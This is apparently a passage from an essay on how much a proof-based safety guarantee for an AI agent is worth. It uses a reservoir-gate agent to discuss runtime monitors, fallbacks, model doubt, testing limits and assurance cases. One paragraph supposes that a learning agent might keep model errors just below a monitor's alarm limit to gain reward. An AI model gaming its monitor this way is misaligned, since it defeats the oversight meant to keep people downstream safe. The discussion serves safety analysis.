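Suppose the hourly change in the lake's level normally differs from the prediction by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The monitor averages these errors over several hours and raises the alarm if the average is above a limit. Engineers set the limit so that the monitor has a 99% chance of detecting the 15 cm surge by the end of the averaging period.

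| Averaging period | Hours per year with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,200 |
| 2 hours | 240 |
| 3 hours | 18 |
| 4 hours | 1 |

To survive the surge with three hours' warning, the dam would need detection within two hours, and a monitor that fast would raise a false alarm about every day and a half. Each false alarm opens the gates, which wastes water and may endanger people downstream. Operators might soon switch the monitor off. Aircraft designers face the same problem with systems that steer a plane away from the ground, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) makes avoiding needless interventions an explicit aim.

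The table is based on the optimistic assumption that errors in successive hours are independent. In a real storm, the model may underestimate the inflow for many hours in a row. Averaging would then remove less of the error, and false alarms would cluster in bad weather.

A bigger surge is easier to detect but leaves less time to respond. A surge that raises the lake by 30 cm per hour would set off the four-hour monitor after about two hours. But a lake that started 75 cm below the crest would overtop it after two and a half hours, before the gates had finished opening.

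Some errors are hard to detect until it is too late. If the model understates the chance of a surge by a factor of three, a month without a surge won't reveal the error. The monitor can respond once a surge begins, but it can't confirm the one-in-a-million figure.

### Tests on robots and aircraft

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turned ModelPlex monitors into verified machine code and ran them on a small wheeled robot. The robot drove towards an obstacle at up to 25 cm per second and completed a control cycle in 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly spent reading its distance sensor. One of its controllers was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The sensor could be wrong by 3 cm in either direction, so the engineers had added a safety margin of about that size.

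Bohrer and colleagues say the monitors did not raise excessive false alarms, but they give no rate. When they simulated obstacles and disturbances that broke the model's assumptions, the monitors detected the violations. The paper is inconsistent about what happened next. According to the text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but according to a caption, the environment caused a collision.

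Mehmood and colleagues tested black-box simplex on simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The fallback used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | With black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
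| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, and the smaller distance is an advantage because the planes made shorter detours. The results show that unreliable controllers can fly safely if the decision module's model is right. They don't show what happens when the model is wrong, because the same flight model was used to simulate the aircraft and to run the check. With 15 aircraft, the closest pair was half a foot outside the limit, which left almost no room for error.

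A check can allow for some error and still be fast. In a simulation of seven simple robots, it took about two milliseconds to check every position they could reach if sensor errors or disturbances stayed within assumed bounds.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a related technique, control barrier functions, to a real F-16 test jet. Such methods adjust the advanced controller's commands only as much as safety requires, instead of switching to a fallback. Mehmood and colleagues point out that the calculation may fail to find a safe adjustment in time.

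### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can check the model only against what is measured. Mitsch and Platzer show that it can safely ignore variables that are irrelevant to the model, such as the temperature of the water in the tank. This is sensible, but it relies on the model to determine which variables matter. Water seeping through a dam can carry soil away from the inside for months without noticeably changing the lake's level, so a monitor based on a model of the level alone would miss it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state, but the model still has to include the hidden part.

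The same fault can also affect both the monitor and the agent. If both use a gauge that always reads half a metre low, every check on the change in level will pass, because the measured changes are still correct. A separately mounted gauge of a different type would expose the fault. The software would then have to determine which gauge was right, and both Schiaparelli's and Hakuto-R's software got a similar decision wrong.

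For some kinds of harm, the first mismatch between the model and reality comes too late to prevent it. If a DNA synthesis machine makes a sequence that its model wrongly classes as harmless, the first contrary observation may be an outbreak. Other harm develops slowly, and every hourly check may pass while residents gradually build closer to the river. Detecting a change is also only part of the task. Zou (2026) writes in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a self-driving car has to recognise when visibility or road conditions leave the expected range and determine what that means for safe operation.

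An agent that learns can make these problems worse. If keeping the lake high increases its reward, it may learn behaviour that keeps the model's errors just below the alarm limit. Engineers would need to test the monitor against the trained agent as well as against random faults.

The fallback controller also has an environment model. At the reservoir, it assumes that the gates will move and that the river below can take the water. An alarm is evidence that the main model is wrong, and the fallback's model probably shares some of its assumptions. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the fallback's safety once the physical assumptions fail. Mehmood and colleagues need an accurate model for their decision module. They don't consider this requirement overly burdensome, because conventional control theory has it too. That is a fair comparison between methods, but it gives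 the dam's owner no extra reason to trust the model.

A good fallback therefore relies on as few assumptions as possible. It might use only an upper limit on inflow instead of a full probability distribution. An open spillway relies on even fewer assumptions because it releases water without a sensor, a motor or software, although a large enough flood can still exceed its capacity.

### Whether a guarantee makes the monitor pointless

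In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but added that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the reservoir's certificate depends on the model, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model is wrong. Without the monitor, the operators might not learn that the proof had stopped applying until water reached the crest. They also need the proof, because agreement between the model and the river doesn't by itself show that the gate policy is safe.

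The objection is stronger against the word "guaranteed". Another commenter on the post also thought the word was a misnomer for one layer of defence among several. An owner who hears that the dam has a safety guarantee may well see no reason to buy a second gauge.

With a monitor, the owner can rely on the claim that either the model holds, or any dangerous mismatch shows up in the measurements at least five hours before overtopping and the fallback then works. This is easier to believe than the claim that the model will always hold. ARIA's planned single certificate for the controller, monitor and fallback would include more of this claim in the proof, but the five-hour figure would still have to come from knowledge of the river.

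## What the guarantee is worth once doubt about the model is counted

The reservoir's owner has to decide whether the agent may run the gates, and the one in a million on the certificate is the risk only if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific reports on possible catastrophes. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion assumes that its own argument has no serious flaw, and far more than one argument in a billion has one. They combine the two possibilities with a standard rule of probability:

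> total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound).

### The reservoir's total risk

If a computer has checked the proof, whether the argument is sound depends mostly on the environment model. Ord and colleagues require only that a model be adequate for its purpose, not that it be correct. The reservoir's model is adequate if the real chance of overtopping is no higher than the certified chance.

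Suppose the owner is 99% sure that the model is adequate, and thinks that the yearly chance of overtopping is 5% if it isn't. The total is

> 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 2,000. That is some 500 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the model is inadequate. It is still 100 times lower than 5%, the risk the owner would assume for an agent without a proof.

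| Change | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000501 |
| Certificate a thousand times stronger (one in a billion) | 0.000500 |
| Certificate ten times weaker (one in 100,000) | 0.000510 |
| Half the doubt about the model (0.5%) | 0.000251 |
| Half the risk if the model is inadequate (2.5%) | 0.000251 |

A stronger certificate barely reduces the risk here, while a study of the river that halves the doubt about the model also halves the risk. A monitor or an open spillway reduces the 5% instead, which is just as valuable.

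The hundredfold reduction is a favourable estimate of the proof's value because it assumes that an agent without a proof would be as dangerous in conditions the model describes well as in conditions it gets wrong. If ordinary testing had already cut the risk in well-modelled conditions to 0.1%, the total risk without a proof would be about 0.15%, and the proof would reduce it only threefold. The 5% may also be too low for an agent that keeps the lake as full as the verifier allows.

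A model that is inadequate this year will probably be inadequate next year too, so the risk doesn't add up from year to year. Over 50 years, an inadequate model would mean a 92% chance of overtopping, so the total risk is about 0.9%. Treating each year as an independent one-in-2,000 risk would give 2.5%. But if 100 dams relied on the same model, there would be a 1% chance that most of them would overtop within those 50 years.

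### Where a figure for the doubt could come from

The 1% in this example is an assumption. To estimate such a figure, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is sound. Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Hospital studies, for example, suggest that staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. A machine-checked proof removes most calculation errors, but it doesn't remove errors in the theory or the model.

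Models have failed even when experts understood the theory and knew the stakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The prediction was too low because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

However, a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, began operating, physicists estimated that the chance of it creating a dangerous form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would mean about a 0.3% chance that the argument contained a mistake. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although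 nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original.

One statistical estimate is that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the share of papers with serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

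Some of the evidence described earlier suggests much higher error rates for environment models. All five groundwater models that hydrologists later checked had made inaccurate forecasts, and all three verified distributed systems had bugs outside their proofs. Both samples are tiny, and most such errors are far less serious than a dam failure. But with 20% doubt about the model instead of 1%, the proof would reduce the reservoir's total risk only fivefold, from the assumed 5% to 1%.

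Statistics on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false would help to estimate the doubt, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting them. A high credibility grade is a reason to lower the doubt, but it doesn't show by how much.

When a risk is estimated at one in a million, doubt about the argument behind the estimate should raise it, because the real risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that such doubt could just as well mean the real risk is lower than the estimate.

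### Three million years of observation

The owner might try to reduce the doubt by observing the model in use. If an error has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n faultless trials the owner can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p faultless trials.

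To keep the model's contribution to the yearly risk to one in a million, the per-step error has to be about 10^-10 per hour. Demonstrating that would take 3 × 10^10 hours, or about 3.4 million years, without an error. Engineers would also have to recognise every error, which is difficult when the model gives only probabilities.

Software engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would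 take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

They found one exception, a system that makes decisions slowly but that engineers can test quickly. The reservoir agent decides once an hour, and a computer might simulate one decision in a tenth of a second. At that speed, 3 × 10^10 decisions would take 95 years on one machine, or about five weeks on 1,000 machines. But the simulator would have to use the environment model, so this would test the agent's software but not the model. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results were trustworthy.

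Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), treats the same problem in Bayesian terms. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for ten years without failing should give it only an even chance of running another ten. For 1,000 hours of testing to justify even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing, the observer must have believed in roughly those odds before the test began.

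Past success with the same methods doesn't add much either. After n successes in n comparable projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the next project's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Norwegian Contractors had built eleven platforms before Sleipner A, so the formula gives Sleipner A a 1/13 chance of failure, or about 8%.

By the same reasoning, ten years without overtopping would lower the reservoir owner's doubt about the model from 1% to about 0.6%. This is a real improvement, but if the model is inadequate and the true risk of overtopping is 5% a year, the reservoir still has a 60% chance of getting through those ten years.

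### A backup that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes support a very strong claim about a simple system by arguing that it has no critical faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this property "perfection" and assign it a probability.

Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other is hardwired and much simpler.

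Suppose the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one has a fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Multiplying works here because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the current demand. If an assessor already knows both probabilities, learning that the simple channel has a fault gives no information about whether the complex one will fail this time. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs would be wrong, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. The result is an upper bound because it assumes that a simple channel with a fault fails whenever the complex one does.

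In reality, assessors don't know the two probabilities exactly, and the same misunderstanding could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for shared faults:

> chance of failure on a demand ≤ C + P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the total in this example to two in 100,000. British assessors commonly reject claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, partly because some shared doubt always remains.

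For the reservoir, the complex channel could be the agent, and the simple channel could be a small verified program that opens the gates at a fixed water level. With the same figures, the product is again one in 100,000. But both channels may rely on the same estimate of the largest possible inflow. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that this estimate is badly wrong, C is 0.001 and the total is about 100 times the product. A more reliable agent or a better proof of the backup program would barely change that total.

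Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has much experience assigning probabilities of perfection. They also note that software with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. They find some support in the record of aircraft software, which has been checked intensively and has very rarely failed.

### Independent models

The owner could also commission a second model and approve the agent only if it passes in both. The certified figure then holds as long as at least one model is adequate. If each has a 1% chance of being inadequate and the errors are independent, there is a 0.01% chance that both are inadequate, and the total risk falls from about 500 in a million to 6 in a million.

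Ord and colleagues describe a similar strategy in a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. The analysis gave three arguments, each of which mattered mainly if the previous ones failed. The first was that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. The second was that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge. The collider's black holes could be dangerous when natural ones are not only if they lost that charge. The third was that stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

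The benefit depends heavily on the two reservoir models being wrong independently of each other. If a tenth of the doubt about each model is shared, say because both teams use the same faulty gauge records, the total risk is about 55 in a million instead of 6 in a million.

Butler and Finelli show that testing can't settle whether two systems fail independently at such low rates. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence predicted. Separate teams of hydrologists may likewise all overlook the upstream dam.

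### Assurance cases

Safety cases, like those required for self-driving cars, are a kind of assurance case, which lays out its argument so that others can challenge each step. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried a method called Assurance 2.0 on the claim that deploying an AI system would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

The method records objections as "defeaters". In one hypothetical example, the developer has successfully tested a procedure for taking a dangerous system offline, and the defeater is evidence that staff would not follow it under pressure. Developers tend to look for reasons to believe their own argument, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for defeaters too. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

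Assurance 2.0 can also combine confidence in the parts into confidence in the whole. For a fragment with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to almost 5%. They expect 99.3% confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

The reservoir's certificate has four premises, which concern the inflow, the gates, the sensors and the absence of anything else that could raise the lake. If nothing is known about how their errors are related, 99% confidence in all four requires the doubts about them to add up to at most 1%, or 0.25% each on average. Gate tests might support such a figure for the gates, but it is much harder to see what could support it for the last premise.

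An AI system's assurance case can also become outdated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which may change in ways the application owner doesn't control. The system in use may then no longer be the one that was assessed.

### Whether any number is defensible

Many safety specialists distrust numbers like the owner's 99%. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantifying confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a comparison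 with past cases.

The probability that the model is wrong is hardest to defend when the error is structural. *AI Harness* (2026), which sets out conditions for certifying AI agents, adds up the probabilities that an assumption fails at each step, but requires outside justification for each one. It treats a failure mode missing from the model as a specification failure with no known probability.

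These objections are strong reasons not to print 0.0005 on a new certificate, but weaker reasons to leave out doubt about the model, because an owner who relies only on the one-in-a-million figure in effect treats that doubt as zero. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider such probabilities an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer probabilities because they can show, before a system goes into use, that there are only limited grounds for confidence in it.

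The formula can also be worked backward from an acceptable total risk. If the owner will accept a yearly risk of one in 100,000 and keeps the 5% figure for the risk when the model is inadequate, the chance that the model is inadequate has to be below about one in 5,500. The owner can ask the engineers whether they would defend that limit, without asking for an exact probability. Ord and colleagues used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They showed that even with a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure needed an argument of its own.

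Comparisons between confidence figures are easier to defend than the figures themselves. According to Barrett and colleagues, the developers of Assurance 2.0 attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend using them to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. For the reservoir, the owner should spend money on the model rather than on a stronger certificate, whether the doubt about the model is 0.1%, 1% or 20%.

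### Compared with testing alone

The same formula applies to a developer who relies only on tests, with "the tests represent future conditions" replacing "the model is adequate". Littlewood and Strigini stress that we can't currently use failure data from one environment to predict reliability in another, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

Suppose similar agents have run other dams for a combined 1,000 years without overtopping. Even if those dams were representative, an observer with no prior opinion would put the chance of overtopping in the next year at about 0.001. Adding the same 1% doubt as before, now about whether the dams are representative, and the same 5% risk if they aren't, brings the total to about 0.0015, three times the figure with the proof. The doubt should probably be larger, because other dams have different rivers,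 gates and neighbours upstream.

Many practical guarantees will combine tests and proofs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) bounds the chance that an agent breaks a security policy, using measured failure rates for the tools around it. For example, an engineer might take a program that removes personal data and test it on 3,000 documents in which that data is already marked. If the program makes no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its error rate, which the proof can then use. The limit is valid only if the test documents resemble those the program will process in use.

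Unlike a proof, testing in the real environment includes influences nobody has thought of. If the upstream dam releases water every spring, a few years of operation will reveal this even if the model has no variable for it. If the dam releases water only once in 50 years, ten years of operation will probably miss it, and so will a proof based only on those ten years of records.
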